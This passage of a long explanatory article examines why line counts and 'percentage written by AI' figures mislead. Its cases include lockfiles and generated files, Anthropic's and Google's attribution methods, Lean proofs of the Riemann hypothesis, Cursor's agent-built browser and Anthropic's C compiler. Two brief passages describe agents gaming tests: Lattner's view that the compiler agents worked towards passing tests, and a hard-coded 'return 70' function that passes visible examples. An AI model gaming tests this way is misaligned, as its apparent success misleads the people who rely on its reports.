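GitHub does not subtract generated files from the totals it shows for a commit or pull request. It hid the text of files in Eisenberg's commit but still displayed all 17,057 additions. Developers have complained about this since at least 2018, when mikiest, in *Feature request*, asked the makers of a browser extension for a way to ignore chosen files, because changes to `yarn.lock` can run to thousands of lines when the real change is tiny. Another extension, aklinker1's *Github: Better Line Counts*, recalculates the totals but subtracts only files that the project has listed in `.gitattributes`.

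LinearB, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, leaves out whatever files each customer tells it to. It warns in *PR Size Metric* that generated files could inflate the figures if customers don't exclude them properly. Two companies with identical code could get different results from the same product if they exclude different files.

Anthropic applies a stricter filter in the dashboard for Claude Code, its coding agent. Its estimate of how much merged code customers wrote with the agent excludes lockfiles, Protocol Buffers output, minified files, build folders, snapshots and any line of more than 1,000 characters. It also counts only "effective lines", which have more than three characters and contain more than brackets or punctuation. The 18-line version of `average_pass` in the first section has 15 effective lines. Its physical count is also 15 but includes different lines,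 because Anthropic's rule keeps the comment and drops the line that contains only `):`.

Anthropic's list of exclusions does not include migrations, and the exclusions apply only to merged pull requests. The dashboard has a separate total for lines that users accepted while working. Swarmia, another analytics company, says in *Claude Code activity breakdown* that its totals for the agent cover all files, including ones that nobody committed. A developer might accept 200 lines while producing a 10-line pull request.

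Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what share of the lines in repositories or commits comes from tools. The Perl developer's figure covers one person with an unusual library. There is therefore no standard correction for published line counts, and readers need to know which files each count left out.

### When an agent runs the tools

Autocomplete can only suggest text for the file a developer is editing, while a coding agent can install packages, run the schema compiler, update the snapshots and commit everything together. Developers did all of this before, but an agent can do it more often, and a careless count will include the generated lines in the agent's output.

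In the date-package example, suppose the developer types her 20 lines herself and asks an agent to install the package. The agent changes one line of the manifest, and the package manager adds 488 lines to the lockfile. If the company credits the agent with everything the developer didn't type, the AI share of the commit is 96%. If it counts the lockfile as code not written by AI, the share is below 1%. If it leaves the lockfile out, as Anthropic does for merged code in the Claude Code dashboard, the share is 5%.

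*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by coding agents and found that only 1.3%, or about 350, added a new dependency. If each of those had added 488 lines to a lockfile, the average across all the pull requests would have risen by about six lines; if each had added 17,057, as Eisenberg's commit did, it would have risen by 222. Rare additions can therefore still distort an average, and the 1.3% excludes updates to existing packages, which also rewrite lockfiles. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) used the same collection of pull requests to compare agents with people. It found that they differed relatively little in the number of lines they added or changed, and more clearly in how many files they touched and how they divided their work into commits. Both studies describe earlier agents than those of late 2026.

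Agents also make it harder to tell generated code from AI-written code. Suppose a program needs a table of 3,000 postal codes, and an agent writes a 40-line script that reads them from a public list and prints the table as Python. The script is AI-written, but the table is generated because the script produced it by fixed rules. If the agent commits both, the project gains 3,040 lines, of which the model wrote 40. But the agent may well delete the script before committing, since it needed it only once. The commit then contains 3,000 new lines of Python, with no familiar file name or compiler's notice that Linguist could use to identify them as generated. The file would be identical if the model had written the table line by line, but then all 3,000 lines would be AI-written.

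## Line counts as a measure of project size: a proof, a browser and a C compiler

Companies also use line counts to show how large a task their AI has completed. The best test of this use comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was about 17 million lines long. Five days later Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines he had produced with colleagues and Claude. The first version was about 224 times as long.

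### Why a proof is a clean test

Both versions are in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A theorem in Lean has a statement, which is the claim being made, and a proof, which a small program called a kernel checks step by step. Both theorems below state that any whole number added to itself gives an even number.

```lean
theorem double_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) := ⟨n, rfl⟩
```

```lean
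theorem double_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) := by
  have same : n + n = n + n := by
    rfl
  have witness : ∃ r, n + n = r + r := by
    exact ⟨n, same⟩
  exact witness
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, and the rest is the proof. The second proof takes six lines instead of one but proves the same statement, so the extra lines add no features. With ordinary software, a longer program may do something extra that no test covers, because tests can compare two programs only on the inputs that somebody thought to try.

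The kernel doesn't check whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and the author forgot to exclude it. So for the comparison, both versions need a valid proof of the same correct statement.

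The long version passed verification within a day. In the joint statement *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof, which several independently written checkers had accepted. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, then checked the 76,000-line version. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that this version's five theorems have the same statements as the original's and that six kernels accepted the proofs. One theorem is the Riemann hypothesis as Lean's library defines it, another restates it, and the other three extend it to a related family of functions.

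Few pairs of large programs could be matched as closely as the old and new releases, but a small gap remains. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* confirms that the file of statements is byte-for-byte identical in both. However, the names in that file get their meaning from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the releases use different versions of it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compared the two builds and found the same top-level definitions but some differences lower down. He has not formally checked that they are equivalent. Nobody has reported a difference that matters, and the definition of the Riemann hypothesis itself reads the same in both.

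### What the ratio compares

The figure of 224 mixes two kinds of count. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the long version, gives that version's length as 17,374,215 lines, counting every line of every file. The figure of 76,000 leaves out comments and blank lines. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, Jay's (2026) article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives both kinds of count for Sernau's release, which also included a longer edition for human readers.

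| Version | Files | Code only | All lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 175,187 | – | 17,374,215 |
| Readable edition | 801 | about 300,000 | about 477,000 |
| Compact edition | 792 | about 76,000 | about 113,000 |

Counting all lines, the original is about 154 times as long as the compact edition and 36 times as long as the readable one. Sernau gave his starting point as about 15 million lines, which is about 197 times his figure of 76,000. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, though the same people and the same model produced both for the same release.

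Both versions also rely on the Mathlib library, which none of these figures include. Mathlib is the long version's only direct dependency, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that it used the official Mathlib files unchanged. According to Lean's website, Mathlib has nearly two million lines. Adding them all to both totals would reduce the ratio from 154 to about nine. Nobody would normally count Mathlib as part of either proof, but if a project copied its libraries into its own folders, its line count would include them without anyone deciding to.

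It is unclear how much of the long version came from scripts, because none of the published totals separates lines Claude wrote from lines a script may have printed. The map's author charts how much each file repeats the one before it, but repetition doesn't show whether a script printed the files, since a model writing thousands of similar files would also repeat itself.

### Used but unnecessary

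The extra length doesn't seem to come mostly from dead code, meaning code that nothing else uses. Volunteers tested this almost at once. According to Jay, they used automatic tools to delete everything the final theorem didn't depend on, which removed at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) reports that the community's wider efforts had cut about a fifth of the code by 26 November.

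So most of the lines were in use, even though a proof existed with fewer than 1% as many. Jay reports that the final argument was only 6.6% of the original's 17.4 million lines. The rest built the tools it needed, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. But the final argument alone was over a million lines, about ten times as long as the whole compact edition.

Sernau would not give much detail about how he shortened the proof, but he said that he replaced defined terms with their full definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then packed the result back into definitions. This let him simplify across files and catch overlap that someone trimming one file at a time would have missed. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. The short version is therefore partly a different proof of the same theorems, which helps explain why the volunteers could shorten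 the original so little by deleting lines.

The compact edition may not be the shortest possible either. Jay quotes a developer who said he had completed about 70% of his own version in 35,000 lines, using a $100 ChatGPT plan. At that rate the full version would take 50,000 lines, though the remaining 30% might be the hardest part.

Counting changes would have been no more informative. Dehaye, a mathematician working on his own shorter reading of the proof, says that people and their agents merged more than 6,000 pull requests in a week, at up to 460 an hour. Over 2,000 of them came after the readable edition replaced the original. During that time, that edition grew from 477,927 lines to 480,238. The number of definitions and results that the final theorem depends on fell by only 1.5%.

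The compact edition compiles in one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer, provided Mathlib is already compiled, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. But the compact edition's 76,000 lines don't measure how hard it was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because Sernau and Claude started with a complete proof, which Alpöge and Claude did not have. The original's line count doesn't measure that difficulty either.

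### More lines, weaker theorems

Line counts are even worse for comparing proofs of different theorems. A week before Alpöge's release, theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, described a Lean project that had verified the Riemann hypothesis up to a height of 100 million. It covered only the zeros of Riemann's function in that limited range, while the full hypothesis covers infinitely many. The project had 240 million lines, or 66 million without documentation and blank lines, and took over 240,000 hours of processor time. The engineering was impressive, but nobody had doubted the result. The code was about 14 times as long as Alpöge's, although the theorem it proved follows from his.

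Anthropic had also used Claude to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which came to 13 million lines according to Xena. Mathematicians have had a proof of that theorem since the 1990s, so Claude's task was to translate known mathematics into Lean and fill in the details. That took almost as many lines as the 17 million for a problem that had been open for 167 years.

### Cursor's browser

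No checker can decide whether a web browser is finished, because there is no statement to check it against. Its developers can support any part of the web's enormous set of standards, well or badly. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes the code editor used in METR's trial, described an experiment in which hundreds of agents worked on a new browser for about a week. In the company's post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin (2026) reported that they had written more than a million lines in 1,000 files. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said on social media that the same project had more than three million lines in thousands of files.

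Truell also wrote that the browser only "kind of" worked and was very far from matching the engines in Chrome and Safari. At first, developers who downloaded the code couldn't compile it. One of them, who writes under the name embedding-shapes, tried a series of recent commits and found none that built. Cursor then repaired the build, and Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI, got the browser running. It displayed real pages legibly but with obvious faults.

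Critics disputed Truell's description of the engine as "from-scratch". The project used libraries from Servo, an open-source browser engine, to read HTML and CSS, the languages that describe a page's content and appearance. It also used QuickJS, an existing program for running JavaScript, and included a copy of Taffy, a page-layout library. Gregory Terzian, who works on Servo, rejected the idea that the agents had merely wired libraries together, but he thought their design could never support a real browser engine. If he is right, most of the million lines were new work, but a better design would have made many of them unnecessary.

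Later that month embedding-shapes published a browser built by one person and one agent in about three days. It had some 20,000 lines and used no outside Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system for tasks such as drawing text. It could display simple pages but did not run JavaScript. Cursor's browser, at a million lines, was 50 times as long. Unlike the ratio between the two proofs, this one can't be read as a difference in verbosity, because Cursor's browser was meant to do more and nobody has measured how many of the extra lines went into things the small one cannot do.

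### Anthropic's C compiler

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents wrote a compiler, which translates C programs into instructions a processor can run. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000 and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust. That is about 20 cents a line, compared with the $10 to $25 that once seemed reasonable.

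Carlini also described what the compiler could do, which is more informative than its line count. It could build version 6.9 of the Linux operating-system kernel for three processor families. It passed about 99% of most compiler test suites, including a demanding one written for GCC, the standard open-source C compiler. The agents had no internet access while they worked, and the compiler used only Rust's standard library.

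Carlini also reported the compiler's limitations. It could not produce the compact 16-bit code that a PC needs at the start of booting Linux, so it called GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable, and he used GCC's for the demonstration. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all optimisations switched off. Carlini had also used GCC during development. When the agents got stuck on Linux, he compiled most of the files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler, which showed them which files were causing the failure.

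Users soon found simpler problems. The first complaint on the project's page was that the compiler could not compile "Hello world", the traditional first program for beginners. On some machines, it failed to find standard files that the program needs. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler project, judged the result a competent textbook design, but saw signs that the agents had worked towards passing tests rather than a general solution.

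Cursor's browser had at least ten times as many lines as this compiler, but the compiler is much better evidence that agents completed a large task. Compiling Linux, a huge program that Carlini's agents did not write, is a test with a clear result, because the compiled version either runs or doesn't. If the agents had needed 300,000 lines to pass it, they would have achieved the same thing with code that was harder to maintain.

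### Sizing the task in advance

Carlini's tests suggest that it is better to measure a project's size by something that exists before the AI starts, such as a set of tests or a program that people have already written. MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, uses both. An AI agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original any number of times, and it gets some example tests. The researchers check whether the new program gives the same output as the original, including on tests the agent has not seen.

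In an early result from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code for working with evolutionary trees. The researchers guessed that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the job.

The 16,000 lines are the length of the original program, so the AI cannot change that figure by padding its own code, generating files or copying libraries. Suppose two models rebuild such a program and pass every test, one in 12,000 lines and the other in 48,000. The second model would appear to have done four times as much if we counted the lines each wrote, even though both rebuilt a 16,000-line program.

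The hidden tests matter because an agent could otherwise write code for the examples alone. If the only test of `average_pass` from earlier were that the scores 40, 60 and 80 give 70, this would pass:

```python
def average_pass(scores):
    return 70
```

A fixed target is still only a rough measure of size, because the original program's length depends on its language and coding style. Whoever chooses the targets could also make a model look better by picking wordy programs, although every model given the same task would benefit equally. A pass rate also doesn't measure the share of the work completed, since the last 1% of a compiler's tests may take longer to pass than the first 50%.

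Rebuilding a program also leaves out much of the original work. The original developers had to decide what the program should do, whereas an agent that can run the finished program can use it to answer almost any question about its behaviour. The method suits programs whose output a computer can compare exactly, which excludes most work on how a product looks or on finding out whether anyone wants it. It does not test whether a colleague could understand or extend the new code. If the original source code was public, the model may also have seen it in training.

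Mathematical statements are even firmer targets, but their length doesn't indicate their difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state in Lean because Mathlib already defines the Riemann zeta function. Xena describes a Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups that needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly because Mathlib doesn't yet have them.

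## Who wrote the code: the shares reported by Anthropic and Google

Companies also report what percentage of their code an AI wrote. Anthropic's latest figure is over 90%, and Google's is 75%. To calculate this share, a company must choose which lines to count and then decide which of them the AI wrote, which is known as attribution. Both choices are difficult because people edit what models write, models edit what people write, and tools add lines of their own. Anthropic has explained part of its method, but Google has said very little about how it calculates its recent figures.

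### Anthropic: a forecast, an estimate and a filing

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. He did not say whose code he meant. By September he was saying that "70, 80, 90 percent of the code is written by Claude" at Anthropic, a remark quoted in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), an economic study of AI coding.

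Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, assessed the forecast in October 2025 in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. Amodei had just told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Greenblatt read the forecast generously, as if it concerned only Anthropic, and still concluded that it had failed. Drawing on public statements and private conversations, some of them with Anthropic employees, he made three estimates:

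- In a minority of teams, AI wrote about 90% of merged lines.
- Across the whole company, it wrote about 50% of merged lines.
- If the count took in all code that was of any use, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away, the AI share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

The company-wide estimates are compatible. If a company merges 1,000 lines, 500 of them written by AI, and its staff also use 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts written entirely by AI, then AI wrote 50% of the merged lines but 90% of all the lines (4,500 of 5,000). Greenblatt preferred the merged count because most people would assume Amodei meant code that stays in the project.

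Two statements from early 2026 also conflicted. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code and that he had made no edits by hand for over two months. The company's announcement, *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, gave a lower figure of 70% to 90% across its teams, even though it counted code written "with Claude Code assistance" and not only code Claude wrote.

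Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a clearer definition. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code's launch in February 2025. A footnote explains that the company's leaders had been quoting a higher figure, "90% or more", because theirs included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covered only lines merged to production, the software that the company runs. The footnote adds that the company's attribution pipeline misses some of Claude's lines. The lines not credited to Claude also include generated code that no person wrote.

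Counting those generated lines could change Claude's share substantially. Suppose Anthropic credits Claude with 80 of every 100 merged lines, and tools generated 11 of the other 20. Without the generated lines, Claude's share would be 80 out of 89, or about 90%.

The newest figure comes from Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing, which LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covered in October. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news flash on the amended filing, Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. "Contributions" might mean lines, commits or pull requests, and might or might not include generated files, so some of the rise since May could come from a change in what was counted.

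| Date | AI share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 70–90% | "The code", without a definition |
| October 2025 | about 50% | Merged lines, by Greenblatt's estimate |
| Early 2026 | 70–90% | Code written with Claude Code's assistance |
| January 2026 | "pretty much 100%" | The company's code, according to Cherny |
| May 2026 | over 80% | Lines merged to production |
| September 2026 | over 90% | Contributions to the codebase |

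If the May and September figures count the same thing, Anthropic probably passed 90% about 14 to 18 months after Amodei's forecast, rather than within six. Greenblatt had expected it to take 9 to 15 months. If generated lines are excluded from the total, Anthropic might have passed 90% by May.

The filing also allows a rough check on how much code people still wrote by hand. It reports over 45 times as much code per engineer per day as the 2024 average. Engineers are unlikely to have written more by hand in 2026 than they merged from all sources in 2024. If they didn't, and if both figures count the same code, at most 1/45 of the total, or about 2%, was hand-written. With Claude's share near 90%, most of the remaining 10% would then be generated lines, or lines by Claude that the pipeline missed.

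### Google: from a quarter to three-quarters

Google did once publish a method. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported in June 2024 that autocomplete was supplying 50% of code characters. They calculated the share as

AI share = accepted characters / (accepted characters + typed characters)

where accepted characters are those in AI suggestions that a developer accepted. The formula leaves out pasted text.

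In October 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at the company, as Fortune (2024) reported. The share had apparently halved in under five months, while Google was promoting these tools. The most likely explanation is that the two figures had different denominators. Suppose new code totals 1,000 characters, of which developers typed 250, accepted 250 from the AI, and pasted or generated the other 500. The AI's share is then 50% by the published formula but 25% of all new code. Google has not said whether the denominators differed.

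In April 2026 Pichai said in an article published by Google (2026) that 75% of new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. In *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed method behind either this figure or the one from October 2024. They point out that the tripling between the two could mean that Google's developers used AI three times as much, or that Google had broadened what it counted as AI-generated.

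Google's 2024 formula suits autocomplete, where a developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. An agent that edits ten files and opens a pull request may leave nothing to accept until a colleague reviews the whole change. The 75% probably includes agents' work, and if so, Google must have extended or replaced the formula.

Employees may also have reasons to raise the share. Google has tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews in some cases, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. An engineer whose review depends on using AI has reason to ask an agent for a two-word edit that would be quicker to type. Greenblatt raised a similar concern about Anthropic, where staff may use Claude as much as possible to learn how to use it and to test their own product.

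In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) told investors that a team working on Google's Chrome browser was on track to finish a two-year project in three months. He gave no new figure for the share of code written by AI. The Chrome claim is much closer to a statement about productivity than such a share is, because it compares the time needed for one job, but Google chose the example and the two years were presumably an estimate.

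### Logs from editors and agents

Editor logs like the ones behind Google's formula show what a developer accepted, but not what happened to it later. Suppose a developer accepts 100 characters, deletes 90 of them and types 90 of her own. Only 10% of the finished code came from the AI, but the formula puts the AI's share at 100 out of 190, or 53%. The formula can also understate the AI's share, because it misses code that a developer copies from a chatbot in a web browser, which the editor records as pasted text.

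The share also differs from the acceptance rate, which companies often publish. Google's developers accepted 37% of the suggestions that stayed on screen for more than three-quarters of a second. An AI that rarely makes suggestions could have a high acceptance rate and still write very little of the code.

Anthropic and Swarmia both show totals of accepted lines for Claude Code, and these totals have the same weakness. Anthropic's total doesn't account for later deletions, and Swarmia warns customers that they can't use its totals to work out what share of their code is AI-written.

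When a team merges a pull request, Anthropic's system collects the added lines and searches its logs for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files, from 21 days before the merge to 2 days after it. It then looks for matches between the merged lines and Claude's output, ignoring differences in spacing, quotation marks and capital letters. If a developer has changed the code by more than 20%, the system doesn't count it as Claude's.

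Anthropic calls the results an underestimate, and they do leave out a lot. A change that waits a month for review may fall outside the window, and the system doesn't detect code that a developer copied from a different AI. But the system could also give Claude too much credit. A developer might type a common line such as `return result` herself in a file where Claude had written the same thing. The dashboard's count of pull requests is even more inclusive, because a pull request qualifies if it has just one line written with Claude Code. A team could therefore report that all its pull requests involved Claude even if people wrote most of the lines.

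Anthropic's internal pipeline may work similarly, but the dashboard excludes generated files from its total, while the May footnote implies that the total behind the company's own figure of over 80% includes them.

### Labels, settings and comments

Many agents sign their work. When Cursor helps with a commit, for instance, it automatically adds a line to the commit message, as Typo's *AI Coding Impact* explains:

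```
Co-authored-by: Cursor
```

Anyone with access to the project can count the labels that mark AI involvement in commits, but each label applies to a whole commit, whether the AI wrote one line of it or all of them. Some commits made with AI help also lack the label. barazany.dev's *How We Measured 65% AI-Written Code (And Why Lines Don't Matter)* describes an engineer's trial of Claude Code with 30 to 40 colleagues. Some of them worked entirely with Claude but made their commits by hand out of habit, which left the label off. The engineer therefore considers 65% a minimum. That holds for the share of commits in which Claude took part, but not for the share of lines, because a labelled commit can contain plenty of hand-written code.

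Linux's developers now require a similar label, `Assisted-by:`, on contributions made with AI. It records that an AI helped without implying that it was the author. According to Michels and colleagues, the same policy forbids AI agents from adding the `Signed-off-by:` line, which certifies a developer's identity.

Most counts of agents' work on public GitHub rely on labels. Amplifying, which publishes such counts, treats them as a provable minimum. It compares its counts with AgentPack, a research dataset of 1.87 million edits by agents between April and October 2025, and finds a similar split between the main agents. This is some evidence that both projects counted the labels correctly. But AgentPack relies on the same kinds of label, so the agreement is not evidence of how much AI-written code is unlabeled.

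Configuration files are another clue. Developers often keep instructions for an agent in the project itself, in a file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. The date that file first appeared shows roughly when the project adopted the tool, but not which lines the agent wrote. Some developers add the file and hardly use the agent, while others use one every day and keep their settings outside the project. Counts of projects have a similar limit. According to Anthropic, the proportion of GitHub projects that show signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, but people may still write most of the code in many of them.

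Comments that credit an AI can be more precise, because they often refer to a particular function. Mao and colleagues used such comments to find the AI-written code for their comparison. Their keyword search found 44,616 files, but they kept only 19,816, since many comments mentioned an AI for other reasons, for example because the program calls ChatGPT while it runs. They then checked by hand 100 functions and 100 whole files that their method had marked as AI-written. According to the comments, 87 of the functions and 98 of the files were AI-written.

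Mao and colleagues also distinguish between code that an AI wrote entirely and code that it helped write. They say that separating the two accurately in a real project is "difficult if not impossible". Code comments can't give an overall share either, because most developers don't say in the code that they used AI.

### Classifiers

A classifier estimates from the code itself whether an AI wrote it, so it needs no labels or logs. *Who is using AI to code?*, by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), is the largest published study of this kind. To train their classifier, they mainly used Python functions from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed, as the human examples. To create the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second write a new function from the description. The paired functions did roughly the same job, so the classifier had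 to learn differences in style rather than in subject.

On examples it had not seen, the classifier scored 0.964 on a measure called ROC AUC. Given a random AI-written function and a random human-written one, it rates the first as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. The share of its verdicts that are right can differ from 96%, because it also depends on where the researchers set the threshold and on how common AI-written code is.

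Suppose a hypothetical classifier correctly flags 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. Its error then depends on the true share of AI-written functions.

| True AI share | Share the classifier flags |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 30% | 31% |
| 90% | 82% |

If AI wrote 30% of the code, the classifier's false positives and false negatives almost cancel out. If AI wrote 5%, the classifier's estimate is nearly double the true share, and if AI wrote 90%, the estimate is well below the true share.

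Daniotti and colleagues applied their classifier to 31 million functions from public GitHub projects. They covered all US developers who wrote Python there and a sample of 2,000 developers from each of five other countries.

| Country | AI-written share of Python functions, December 2024 |
|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% |
| Germany | 24.3% |
| France | 23.2% |
| India | 21.6% |
| Russia | 15.4% |
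| China | 11.7% |

In the US, newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, while the most experienced developers used it for 28%. The figure for China may be unrepresentative because many developers there use a different site, Gitee. The figures cover only open-source Python. They also predate the spread of coding agents, so the shares today are probably much higher.

The training examples were also more clear-cut than real code. A model had written all of each AI example, whereas developers often rewrite parts of what a model gives them, and the classifier still has to label the mixed function as either AI-written or human-written. It may also be less accurate on code from newer models, whose style differs from that of the models that wrote its training examples.

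These shares are percentages of functions, not lines. If 30% of functions are AI-written and each is twice as long as a human-written one, AI wrote 60 lines for every 70 that people wrote, or 46% of all lines.

The classifier's estimate also casts doubt on Anthropic's early figures. It suggests that AI wrote 30% of US developers' Python functions at the end of 2024, while Anthropic's share was in the low single digits until February 2025. Anthropic's engineers are unlikely to have used AI so much less than other programmers. Anthropic says that people in those years copied short pieces of code from a chatbot into their editors. A classifier can recognise that code, but a pipeline that relies on agents' logs would probably miss it. The rise from almost nothing to over 80% may therefore partly reflect a move to tools that leave better records.

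### Records for each line

Some newer tools record who wrote each line when it is written, so nobody has to work it out later. pkgstats' *ai-attribution* prints a summary after every commit. Its example has 142 AI lines, 38 human lines and 4 mixed lines, which it reports as 77% AI. The mixed lines count towards the total but not towards the AI's share, which would be 79% if they did. The difference would be much larger in a project where people rewrite most of what the agent produces.

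Git AI, which sells a rival to Anthropic's dashboard, ties its records to Git so that a company can see how much AI-written code people later rewrite or delete. Companies could use these records to answer questions that they can't answer from a share measured at the time of merging. But records of this kind leave out the work of developers who never installed the tool, and they can't establish who wrote the code that existed before it was installed. When someone installs ai-attribution in an existing project, a single setting labels the earlier code as either AI-written or human-written.

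No such format is yet standard, so two companies that both keep records for each line could still handle mixed or generated lines differently.

### One pull request, seven shares

Suppose an agent drafts 100 lines. A developer deletes 40 of them, rewrites 20 and adds 20 of her own. The change includes a new schema, from which a compiler generates another 120 lines. She commits everything together, and the team merges 200 lines:

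| Origin | Lines |
|---|---|
| Agent, unchanged | 40 |
| Agent, then rewritten by the developer | 20 |
| Developer | 20 |
| Schema compiler | 120 |

The AI's share of this pull request could be any of the following.

| Method | AI lines | Total lines | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-author label on the commit | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Agent's lines plus the compiler's, if the agent ran it | 180 | 200 | 90% |
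| Agent's lines, including rewritten ones, without generated lines | 60 | 80 | 75% |
| Accepted lines divided by accepted plus typed | 100 | 140 | 71% |
| Agent's unchanged lines, without generated lines | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| Agent's lines, including rewritten ones | 60 | 200 | 30% |
| Agent's unchanged lines only | 40 | 200 | 20% |

The 71% comes from applying Google's 2024 formula to lines instead of characters, and assumes that the developer typed the 20 rewritten lines in full. Under the rules of Anthropic's dashboard, the share would be 50% if she changed those lines by more than 20%, and 75% if she changed them by less. Those shares fall to 20% and 30% if the total includes generated lines, as it seems to in Anthropic's own figure for May.

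Most of these methods are reasonable for some purpose. A security team that wants to review every change an AI touched might use the commit label, while a lawyer who wants to know how much of the code a person wrote would need the rewritten lines listed separately. A published percentage is hard to interpret unless the company says which method it used.

### Why a correct share does not give the time saved

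Even with perfect attribution, we could not convert the share of lines written by AI into a gain in speed. A 90% share would mean a tenfold gain only if writing code were the whole job, every line took equally long, and the AI's lines took no human time.

Let c be the fraction of a job that people used to spend writing code, and let s be the fraction of that time the AI saves. If nothing else changes, then

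speed-up = 1 / (1 − c × s)

Jones, cited in the first section, puts coding at 25% of the cost of software. With c at 0.25 and s at 0.9, the speed-up is 1.29, far short of ten. If the 10% of lines that people still write are the hardest and used to take half the coding time, s is 0.5 and the speed-up is 1.14. Time spent instructing the AI and checking its work would reduce the speed-up further, although help with design or debugging would raise it.

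Greenblatt guessed that a 90% share at Anthropic would make engineers less than twice as fast. A reader of his post replied that a gain below fourfold would be surprising, because good companies hold merged code to a high standard whoever wrote it. With s at 0.9, the formula gives a gain below twofold if coding took up less than 56% of the engineers' time, and a fourfold gain if it took up 83%. The second figure seems too high for most engineers, who also have to plan, review and debug.

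Greenblatt's own argument was that AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day by hand, then starts asking an agent for another 900 lines of charts and small tools that she wouldn't otherwise have written. The AI's share goes from zero to 90%, but she still writes her 100 lines and saves no time on them. The extra code can be useful and meet a high standard, so the reader's point about quality doesn't refute the argument.

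Output also appears to have grown much less than the shares might suggest. Anthropic reported that its teams wrote 70% to 90% of their code with Claude Code's assistance and that its engineers were merging 67% more pull requests a day. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that a developer who goes from no AI to a 30% share makes 2.4% more commits per quarter, and a later version of their study, cited in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, puts the increase at 3.6%. Commits and pull requests are imperfect measures too, and Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their study to establish cause and effect.

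In remarks quoted by Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*, Amodei said that a company where AI writes 90% of the code usually still needs "just as many software engineers" to edit the code, write the hardest 10% or supervise AI models. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the work of building its models at a time when it was writing around 90% of the code.

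The share can also understate the time saved. If an agent spends an hour tracing a fault that would have taken a developer two days to find, and she then types the one-line fix herself, the AI has written 0% of the change but saved her most of two days.

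## 100,000 GitHub developers: far more lines, few more releases

A share of lines doesn't measure how much more software people finish. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they started using AI and counted their output at each stage, from lines of code to published releases. After adopting coding agents, developers changed several times as many lines on average but published only about a fifth more releases. Both figures need careful interpretation, because a few enormous commits can dominate a line count and most of the developers had no recent releases to compare with.

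### How the researchers identified adopters

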